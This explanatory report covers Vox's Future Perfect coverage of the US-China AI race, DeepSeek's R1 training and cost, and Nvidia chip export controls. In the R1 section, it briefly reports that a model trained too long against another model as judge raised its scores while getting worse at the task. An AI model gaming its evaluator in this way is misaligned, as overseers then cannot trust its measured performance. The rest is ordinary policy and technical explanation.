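# Vox's Future Perfect on the US-China AI race and DeepSeek

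## What Future Perfect is and what it has published on China and AI

Future Perfect is a section of Vox, an American news site that specialises in explaining current events. It covers large problems that its founders thought other newsrooms neglected, such as global poverty, factory farming, pandemics and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2023 its writers, with a few colleagues on other Vox desks, have written several times about the contest between the United States and China to build the strongest AI. They wrote about it when the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap, capable models in January 2025, when the Trump administration let the American chip designer Nvidia sell more of its AI chips to China in July and December of that year, and when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic quarrelled in early 2026. American AI companies often claim that the US has to build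 the most powerful AI first because otherwise China will, and this claim recurs throughout the coverage.

### Origins

Future Perfect opened on 15 October 2018 under Dylan Matthews, a senior correspondent, and Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the launch with a $380,000 grant over 14 months, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). Vox planned a twice-weekly newsletter and a weekly podcast alongside the articles. A year later, Matthews traced the idea to discussions with his longtime editor, Ezra Klein, about what they would write if their only instruction was to cover the most important things in the world, especially those that few others covered.

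Their answer drew on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Matthews had already explained the movement to Vox readers and written about giving a kidney to a stranger. Kelsey Piper, one of the first staff writers, came from the movement and had run the effective altruism group at Stanford as a student. In *Future Perfect*, a talk on the section's first year, she recalled first hearing rumours of the project at an effective altruism conference.

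In *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Piper said that Future Perfect's founders wanted it to be "heavily inspired by effective altruism". She also said, "We're not an effective altruist outlet", because the section covers things that the movement would not rank as priorities. In the job advertisement *Vox's Future Perfect is hiring*, Piper (2021) still called it "effective-altruism-inspired".

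Future Perfect's roots in effective altruism matter a good deal for its AI coverage. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a possible catastrophe for humanity, and Piper made that case in Vox within months of the section's launch. She told Wiblin and Harris that she hoped wide coverage would lead people to see a friend's decision to work on AI safety as sensible, and not as something out of a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult". So the section was already worried that powerful AI might be dangerous whoever builds it when it began covering China. A reporter with that worry will naturally ask whether anyone should be racing, as well as who is ahead.

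### Funders and disclosures

Rockefeller's funding ran out in 2019, and other donors followed. The *Future Perfect* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists James McClave for 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators for 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. BEMC was still a funder in 2026, according to a disclosure by Sigal Samuel, a Future Perfect writer since 2019, in Vox's *The one question everyone should be asking after OpenAI's deal* (2026).

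She disclosed that Vox Media, then Vox's parent company, had a partnership agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. She also disclosed that Future Perfect was partly funded by the BEMC Foundation, "whose major funder was also an early investor in Anthropic", OpenAI's rival and the maker of the chatbot Claude. Adam Clark Estes, who covers technology for Vox, disclosed only the OpenAI agreement in Vox's *DeepSeek is bad for Silicon Valley* (2025). The difference would make sense if BEMC funds Future Perfect but not Vox's other desks.

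The investment in Anthropic by BEMC's main funder matters more here than on most subjects because Anthropic is a party to the dispute. The company campaigns for tighter limits on the chips that China may buy. When it announced a donation to the advocacy group Public First Action, it said it supported efforts to "tighten export controls on advanced chips" and on the equipment that makes them. Such limits hold back Chinese companies whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's. If the funder still holds a stake, an article in favour of the controls, such as the one Matthews wrote in July 2025, happens to serve that person's financial interests. OpenAI has an interest too, since it competes with the same Chinese models and has a business agreement with Vox Media, which published every article discussed here.

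Vox says its reporting "remains editorially independent" and that the funders "do not have any editorial input into our content". Piper made a slightly weaker claim about the early years, saying that Rockefeller "did not give us very much editorial direction", which she thought healthy. Vox and Piper both had a reason to say these things, but the articles do not clearly support the suspicion that funders steer the coverage. Samuel's 2026 piece is much harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic, which would fit the suspicion about BEMC but counts against any suspicion about OpenAI. She also criticized Anthropic for its deal with the data company Palantir and for dropping a safety promise, and her main target was the case for racing China, which Anthropic itself makes. Donors more likely influenced the coverage by paying for a desk whose writers take AI risk seriously and write what people with that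 concern tend to write.

### Three desks and seven articles

Future Perfect is one of several teams at Vox, and the others approach AI differently. Estes introduced himself to readers as "a casual user and a curious one" and asked what a free model that rivals expensive ones would do for people like him. Joshua Keating, who writes about foreign policy as part of Vox's political coverage, began *The fierce debate behind Trump's move on selling AI chips to China* (2025) by asking who had won in Washington. He answered that Nvidia and its allies in the administration had prevailed over the officials and advisers who want to keep advanced chips from China. Matthews wrote about a similar decision five months earlier in *Trump just handed China a major advantage on AI* (2025), and spent much of his opening explaining why chips have come to matter so much to the balance of power between states.

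Piper said in 2019 that Vox's science, health and climate reporters regularly contributed to Future Perfect, so a writer's home team is only a guide to the outlook of a piece. The section did not keep to its original hope of writing at a distance from the news cycle. Matthews published two days after Nvidia's chief executive announced the July reversal. Piper wrote about DeepSeek in consecutive weeks, and in the second week's article, Vox's *You're wrong about DeepSeek* (2025), she asked why everyone was talking about it. The exception is the earliest article, Samuel's general case from March 2023 for slowing AI down, which treated competition with China as one objection to answer.

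| Date | Author | Writer's desk | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Samuel | Future Perfect | Slowing AI development is possible, and fear of China is a poor reason not to try |
| About 24 January 2025 | Piper | Future Perfect | DeepSeek's new models are a real technical achievement |
| Late January 2025 | Estes | Technology | Cheap, open models are bad for Silicon Valley's giants and may be good for users |
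| 31 January 2025 | Piper | Future Perfect | DeepSeek's model is good, but equally good American ones drew far less attention |
| 16 July 2025 | Matthews | Future Perfect | Allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip undoes a three-year effort to limit China's AI |
| 10 December 2025 | Keating | Politics | Allowing sales of the stronger H200 is a win for Nvidia, against a policy that began under Trump himself |
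| 4 March 2026 | Samuel | Future Perfect | An American victory loses its point if the US becomes a surveillance state too |

Two of these five writers have since left. Piper moved to The Argument, a new liberal magazine, in August 2025, according to Semafor's *The left gets a new publication*. The Argument's *The Team* lists AI among her subjects there. Vox's *Dylan Matthews* describes Matthews as the section's head writer since 2018. He was leaving by October 2025, according to Roush (2025) in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*, and started at Coefficient Giving in December, according to Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews*. Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker, formerly called Open Philanthropy, that has long been associated with effective altruism. Bryan Walsh, another member of the Future Perfect team, followed Matthews there in August 2026, as Roush (2026) reported in *Walsh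 departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*.

Vox changed owners the same summer. Lupa Systems (2026), James Murdoch's holding company, announced on 8 July that it had completed its purchase of the site. Six weeks later, Vox laid off four employees and narrowed its coverage to five areas. *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition* (Katz, 2026) lists these as changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. A source told Katz that the layoffs were unrelated to the new owner. AI is not on the list by name, though the contest with China could fit under "shifting power".

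### The vocabulary

Compute is processing power, which in this debate means, in practice, the advanced chips that companies use to build and run AI models. Most of these are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which can do very many simple calculations at once. Matthews called compute "a very odd commodity" because so few companies can produce it. Nvidia, by far the largest supplier, designs most of the best chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. New factories take years to build. A government with influence over any of these companies can therefore affect how much compute another country gets, which it could hardly do with a commodity that dozens of countries produce.

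AI companies use compute for training and inference. Training is building a model. Engineers run enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the network's predictions. For a leading model, this can take thousands of chips weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, when chips use its weights to calculate a reply to a user. One reply takes little compute, but a popular service produces millions of them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer, need more inference for each question. Training benefits most from raw calculating speed, while inference often depends more on how quickly a chip can move data in and out of its memory. A chip can therefore be mediocre at one and excellent at the other, and much of the dispute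 over Nvidia's H20 chip was about this difference. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* explains that Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below the performance limits in the American rules.

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone may download, run on their own machines and alter without asking the developer. Estes distinguished this from open source, a term from ordinary software, because DeepSeek published its weights but withheld its training data and code. Outsiders can therefore use the model freely without knowing exactly how to make another. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access over the internet. Releasing the weights makes a model harder to control, since a company can cut off a customer's access but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

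Export controls are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. The American controls on AI chips date from 2022 and cover advanced chips and the machinery for making them. A licence requirement can amount to a ban. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send H20 chips to China, which in effect meant it could not send them at all, according to *Trump just handed China a major advantage on AI*. Officials were later able to reopen the trade by promising to grant the licences, without repealing any rule.

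### The race argument

The claim that America must beat China in AI has wide support in the industry. Samuel wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta have cited the prospect of a Chinese victory to justify moving fast. President Trump used similar language after DeepSeek's release. Estes reported him saying that American industry must be "laser-focused on competing to win".

1. Whoever builds the most powerful AI first could be the dominant world power for a very long time.
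2. If the United States does not build it first, China will.
3. China's government suppresses dissent, surveils its citizens and answers to no one, so a world under its dominance would be much worse than one under American dominance.
4. The United States can be sure of coming first only if it builds as fast as it can, and the dangers of building that fast are smaller than the danger of losing.
5. Therefore the United States should build the most powerful AI as fast as it can.

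Most of this follows Vox's summary of what the companies say. The step about speed and its dangers is usually implicit, but the conclusion needs it. Someone who believed only the first three steps could just as well favour a treaty that slowed both countries down, or slowing China alone. The prediction that China will get there if America does not also assumes that Chinese developers are willing and able to build such a system, and that they would probably carry on even if the Americans held back. There is some direct testimony of willingness from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in a 2024 interview cited by Estes that his company, like OpenAI, was aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

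People who accept the argument can still draw different policies from it, because a lead depends on how fast both countries advance. Anthropic describes the lead of America and its democratic allies as "tenuous" and wants Washington to protect it with stricter chip controls and measures against distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The Trump administration also talks of winning, and in 2025 it twice decided to let Nvidia sell chips to China.

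## DeepSeek's early-2025 models: was the alarm justified?

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose chat model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Both were open-weight. On mathematics and programming tests, R1 did about as well as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. According to the journalist Garrison Lovely in *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, DeepSeek charged developers about a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price.

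Specialists noticed at once, and most other people a week later, when DeepSeek's free chatbot app reached the top of Apple's download chart. On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked Americans who had assumed they led in technology. The next day Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, a single-day record. Estes reported in Vox that technology stocks as a whole lost nearly $1 trillion.

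Politicians and commentators worried that China had caught up with the United States, while investors worried that if good models were this cheap to make, Nvidia's customers would need fewer chips.

### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek began with V3's base model, a network that it had trained to predict text and had not yet taught to hold a conversation. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a first experiment, R1-Zero, that used nothing else. Each round of training went roughly like this:

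1. The program picks questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, setting out its reasoning first and its final answer after.
3. Fixed rules score each answer. A maths answer has to match the known result, and a computer program has to pass a set of tests. The model also earns credit for keeping to the required format.
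4. The program compares each score with the other 15. An answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. The program changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far one round can move the model.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

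The rules check only the final answer. Even so, the model's written reasoning grew longer as training went on, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American math competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent over 10,400 rounds of training.

R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese in one answer and wrote poorly outside its training subjects. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, which people and V3 had rewritten from R1-Zero's correct answers. A second round of reinforcement learning added a reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek then had the resulting model answer many questions, kept about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing and other ordinary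 tasks, and trained on all of it. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working for tasks such as essays, which nobody has a simple rule for scoring. When they trained R1 for too long with another model as the judge, its scores rose while its performance on the task got worse. They also credit the base model, V3, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning brought out an ability that V3 partly had, so the cost of R1 has to include the cost of V3.

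### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the American export rules of 2022. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). At the $2 hourly rental price DeepSeek assumed, that would cost $5.576 million. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same price, according to Guo and colleagues.

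That sum covers only the successful runs. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and trial experiments on designs, methods and data. The sum also leaves out salaries and the cost of running the model for users. The $2 is hypothetical too, because DeepSeek used its own cluster, and a company has to buy 2,048 chips before it can use them for two months. The V3 total also seems to omit the cost of training an early R1-type model. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on answers from such a model, and the 5,000 hours listed for that stage are far too few to have trained the R1-type model itself.

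Estes compared the figure with the "billions of dollars" that American companies had collectively spent training their models, but this sets one run against several companies' whole programmes. He also gave a fairer comparison, an estimate of $100 million to $640 million for Meta's open model Llama 3.1. Even the low end is about 18 times V3's cost. If the estimate counts roughly the same things, DeepSeek was much more efficient, though not nearly as cheap as the headlines suggested.

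### Piper and Estes

In her first column on DeepSeek, written before the market fell, Piper explained why the new models were a technical achievement. She summed up her explanation in Vox a week later, writing that DeepSeek had "gotten great mileage out of teaching their model to figure out quickly" what it would have answered with a lot of time to think. She called this a key step in earlier machine learning breakthroughs. She may have been thinking of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go whose network learned to quickly guess the move that a long search would have chosen.

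Her description suits V3 better than R1. V3 learned to give better short answers from a reasoning model's long ones, and DeepSeek used the same method to improve six smaller models made by Alibaba and Meta. R1-Zero instead improved by taking longer to answer.

In the second column, Piper asked why the public notices some AI advances and misses others that are just as good. R1 was a good model, she wrote, but so were OpenAI's o1 and o3, and R1 stood only fourth on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Google's Gemini was first, and hardly anyone outside the industry was discussing it. DeepSeek reported a joint first place for R1 on 24 January, but that was in a version of the ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers. The blogger Zvi called R1 "a notch below o1" in quality in *On DeepSeek's r1*, but thought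 the price made up for it.

DeepSeek's own comparison supports the same conclusion. R1 roughly matched o1 on the AIME, scoring 79.8 percent to o1's 79.2, but it scored well below o1 on a test of short factual questions, 30.1 percent to 47.0.

Piper compared R1 to ChatGPT. OpenAI had put GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, on a free test site months before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Piper tried it and was impressed, as were others who followed AI closely, but almost nobody else noticed. It drew worldwide attention once OpenAI put it into a simple chat window. R1 also reached the public in an easy-to-use app, which showed the model's reasoning as it worked. The app was free, while unlimited use of o1 cost $200 a month. Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* likewise puts the free reasoning model first among the causes of R1's success and its Chinese maker second.

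The dates support Piper. DeepSeek had published its cost figure in December and R1 on 20 January, so investors who sold on the 27th were reacting to old technical news. A commentator quoted in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* took the delay as proof that markets are inefficient. That goes a little too far, because the app's popularity was new evidence of how readily people would leave ChatGPT for a free rival.

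Estes was less interested in who was ahead. In Vox he described hitting a paywall whenever AI tools started to look useful, and he hoped that cheap open models would let more companies and scientists build things with AI. He wrote that DeepSeek's popularity showed the rivalry "doesn't have to be a zero-sum game", though he admitted this might be wishful thinking. The app refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek also stored American users' data in China, but people could avoid that by downloading the model and running it on their own machines.

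Estes's point about zero-sum games is sound for users but weaker for governments. An American business that saves money with R1 gains, and so does DeepSeek. But Trump and the AI companies were talking about which country would have the most powerful systems, where one side's gain can be the other's loss.

### A better case for alarm

Many people rejected the Sputnik comparison at the time. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought the comparison revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* called the models impressive but denied that China had caught up. A reader could accept both points and still worry about R1.

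Ball (2025) pointed out in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* that r1 was the first model to match o1 publicly, which put DeepSeek ahead of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A company with a reported 100 to 150 engineers and second-rate chips had come second in the world at the technique the whole industry was pursuing. It then published its method, so anyone with a strong base model and a large set of questions with checkable answers could try to repeat it. On this view, r1 mattered because it showed how short OpenAI's lead was.

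R1 made it easier to believe that China would build very powerful AI if America did not, which supports the argument for racing. But if rivals can copy each advance within months, R1 also made it harder to believe that America could get safely ahead by building faster.

One reply is that DeepSeek was building on what other labs had already done. OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly investigating whether it had trained on ChatGPT's output. Guo and colleagues deny adding such material on purpose but acknowledge that V3's training data, which came from the web, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If those answers helped, R1 shows that catching up is cheaper than leading, but it is little evidence of whether China could take the lead. A company that has to recover the cost of leading from its customers would still have reason to worry.

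### Chips and prices since then

Investors were wrong to fear for chip demand. They worried, as Where's Your Ed At's *Deep Impact* described it, that the big technology companies had justified some $200 billion of spending by treating costly models as unavoidable. Those companies went on to spend more. The latest edition of Stanford's AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), up from $109 billion in the previous edition. Those totals cover much besides chips, but Nvidia plainly did not run short of customers, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

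Some people predicted this during the panic. *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that better methods and more compute are complementary. If a method gets more out of each chip, a company with many chips gains too, and reasoning models need more inference than other models. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this view, but spending since then supports it.

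The investors had a point about prices, and Estes had a better one. Hale (2026) reported in *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* that by June 2026 many American technology firms were turning to DeepSeek because of the cost of American models. The consulting firm Accenture told many of its employees to spend no more than $29 a month on Claude, according to Wright (2026) in *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*. DeepSeek had just released a free tool for running models, which Wright thought could draw more American businesses to Chinese models.

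Estes's hope that the most advanced AI would be open now looks less likely to be fulfilled. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company would keep its models open. *The Open-Source AI Revolution Is Starting to Hit a Wall* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will now withhold the weights of some models unless further analysis shows that release is safe. The policy applies to any model that reaches the highest of three risk levels in cyber-offence, chemical and biological danger, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

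### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek did not keep its lead among Chinese developers. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American ones. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, it put the model about eight months behind the frontier.

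CAISI's job includes advancing American leadership in AI, so its verdict is not neutral, but the research group Epoch AI arrives at much the same number. On its index, which combines many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. R1 came out four months after OpenAI first showed o1, so by that rough measure, the alarm of January 2025 came when the gap was near its smallest.

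Other measurements make the race look much closer. The AI Index put the two countries' best models 2.7 percent apart. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

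These figures conflict less than they seem to. A percentage gap in test scores can mean a longer or shorter time lag, depending on how fast the leaders are improving. If their scores rise by 10 percent in a year, a 6 percent gap is about seven months of progress.

Measuring the gap in months has its own problem, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Companies release models every few months, so there is rarely an American model with the same score to count from. If a Chinese model scored 150 in September, and American models had scored 148 in January and 153 in May, China would be eight months behind counting from January but four counting from May. Using a straight line between the two American scores to estimate when the US reached 150 gives a gap of a little over six months.

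The biggest change since R1 is the number of Chinese companies near the front. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a world ranking for agentic coding, in which a model does programming tasks largely by itself, and Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst said that Moonshot's newest Kimi model showed this was not a one-off. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against a changing group of dozens in China. The better case for alarm looks strongest here. Piper was right that R1 was one good model among several, and since then several Chinese companies have each produced good models in turn.

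That has not put any of them in the lead, and the gap may be widening again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

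## Selling Nvidia chips to China: the 2025 reversals

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The Biden officials behind the policy believed America had to stop China from developing advanced AI first, according to WIRED's *Why Trump Flip-Flopped on Nvidia Selling H20 Chips to China*. Nvidia responded to each limit by designing a chip that fell just within it, and officials then tightened the limit. Trump tightened it again in April 2025, then loosened it in July and again in December.

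| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department bars chips that combine fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, including the H100. Nvidia slows the links and sells China the H800 |
| October 2023 | Officials drop the test for links and judge chips mainly on arithmetic speed, which bars the H800. Nvidia designs the H20 |
| January to May 2025 | Biden issues a worldwide system of chip quotas, and Trump scraps it before the main parts take effect |
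| April 2025 | Officials require a licence for the H20 |
| July and August 2025 | Trump promises the licences, then asks for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the H200, for 25 percent |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review H200 sales case by case |
| November 2026 | The department restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

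In *Trump just handed China a major advantage on AI*, Matthews dated the ban to October 2023, but that was the date of the second rule, and the H100 had already been off limits for a year. His opening correctly describes the effort as lasting nearly three years.

The April restriction left Nvidia with chips it could not sell, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge, Fortune (2025) reported. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay 15 percent of their China sales revenue in exchange for export licences. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) treats the payment as more important than the chips, which it considers unlikely to change China's position in AI. If a company can pay for an exemption, other governments have less reason to believe the rule was about security.

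### What the H20 can and cannot do

Nvidia made the H20 much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but gave it more memory and higher memory bandwidth. The H20 can therefore hold a larger model and move data in and out of memory faster.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (trillion 8-bit operations a second) | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

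A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, a chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory and do about two operations with each weight, or 140 billion in total. The H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and only half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so its slow arithmetic hardly matters. It can generate about 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100, which takes 21 milliseconds to read the same weights.

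The H20's advantage shrinks when a service has many users, because a chip can read the weights once and use them for everyone. On these figures, the H100 pulls ahead at about 45 simultaneous users. But a chip also has to reread each user's conversation for every new token, which favours the H20 again, especially when reasoning models write long answers.

In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the model's weights, and its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. When it is, an H20 could take up to 6.7 times as long as an H100. DeepSeek trained V3 in two months on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. Training it on the same number of H20s could have taken more than a year.

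The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic and has better memory than either the H100 or the H20. In *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, Zvi quotes Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, who called the H200 six times as powerful as the H20. That figure is about right for training but far too high for the example above, where the H200 generates 69 tokens a second and the H20 generates 57.

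### Matthews against the H20 sales

Matthews thought compute had become a strategic commodity, much as oil did in the last century. Both are scarce, armies and industries depend on both, and whoever controls the supply has power over everyone else. Control over compute is unusually tight because it rests with Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Chips also differ from oil in a way that strengthens his case. A country burns its oil and has to buy more, but a chip keeps working for years, so the US government cannot undo a sale by later changing its policy.

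He also needed to show that the controls were hurting China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, had said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang might have said this in the hope of getting the controls lifted, but the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out that China's premier, Li Qiang, has also named the lack of Nvidia chips as a limit on the country's AI.

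According to IFP, Stapp's think tank, three Chinese firms had ordered over 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, which would have more than doubled China's stock of the chip. Matthews noted that the H20 cost half as much as the H100, and he expected the sales to greatly speed up China's model development and data-centre construction. His point about construction is more convincing, because the H20 is poor at training models. More chips for inference would still help with training indirectly, because a company could run its products on H20s and keep its better chips for research. The kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1 also involves a lot of inference.

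China was also getting chips that it could not legally buy. A week before the July announcement, Bloomberg reported on plans for data centres in the Gobi Desert that called for over 115,000 high-end Nvidia chips, with no explanation of how the builders would obtain them. Matthews concluded that Trump had probably now made it legal for them to buy what they needed. That conclusion goes too far, because the builders wanted chips for training and the July decision covered only the H20. It became more accurate in December, when Trump allowed sales of the H200.

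### Finding smuggled chips

Matthews considered two technical remedies for smuggling. The first is location verification. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, and light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower, so the likely limit is 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply, and a smuggler could only lengthen that time.

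A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because network congestion might add 20 milliseconds to a message from a chip that never left Singapore, so an inspector would need to follow up. The method also works well only with a server fairly near each buyer. A smuggler who managed to extract the secret key could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place.

The other remedy is a remote shut-off, which would let Nvidia or the government disable a chip that turned up in the wrong country. But a hacker who learned how to send the command could disable chips anywhere, including in American data centres and hospitals. Nvidia raised this objection in August 2025, saying such switches would be a gift to hackers, after Chinese officials had summoned the company to explain whether the H20 contained one. Location checks are less risky because a hacker who broke into the system could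 locate chips but not turn them off.

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require some means of tracking exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026.

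The version that passed is weaker than the idea Matthews described. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that timed signals are only one of several options, and that the Commerce Department could settle for "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler might anticipate. The department would have up to a year to impose any of these measures. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the bill and two others on chips. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach all three to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, but it had not done so by 4 December.

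### Keating on the H200

Keating described the H200 decision as a win for Nvidia and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, over the China hawks in both parties. The hawks see AI as a contest for military and economic power and want to deny China the means to compete. Keating thought Trump cared more about making deals than about a long rivalry with China. A president with those priorities will treat chip controls as something to trade for a share of the revenue or for Chinese concessions on other goods.

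In Vox, Keating also traced the policy back further than Matthews did, to Trump's first term, when the administration cut off American components to the Chinese technology companies ZTE and Huawei. An analyst he interviewed thought those bans first made Chinese leaders think seriously about escaping their dependence on American-controlled chips. If so, Beijing had been working on the problem for years before Biden's officials wrote their rules, and it had little reason to stop when Trump relaxed them. Keating reported that China was already limiting its companies' purchases of Nvidia chips.

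### The best case for each side

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a detailed case for the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published two days after Nvidia's shares crashed in January 2025. His company competes with DeepSeek, but most of his argument can be checked. He estimated that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given ability to about a quarter each year. DeepSeek's V3 was also somewhat weaker than American models from a year earlier, which he counted as halving the cost again. Training V3 for one-eighth of what those models cost would therefore have fit the trend, and would not have shown that chips had stopped mattering.

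Like OpenAI's Noam Brown, he did not expect efficiency to reduce the demand for chips. He thought that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000, of several types. He argued that a country could get tens of thousands of chips through loopholes and smuggling but would struggle to get millions. If the controls held, America and its allies would be the only ones with such AI for a time, and might use it to build better systems and extend their lead.

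The United States has far more compute than China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* (2025) puts the US share at nearly 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing resources, and Epoch AI put China's at about 15 percent that year. China will struggle to close that gap with its own factories. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* gives estimates that China is five to fifteen years behind in chip manufacturing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the number of chips China gets matters much more than the model. A country with more chips can also try more ideas, so it will tend to find better methods. OpenAI, for example, used most of its 2024 compute for research.

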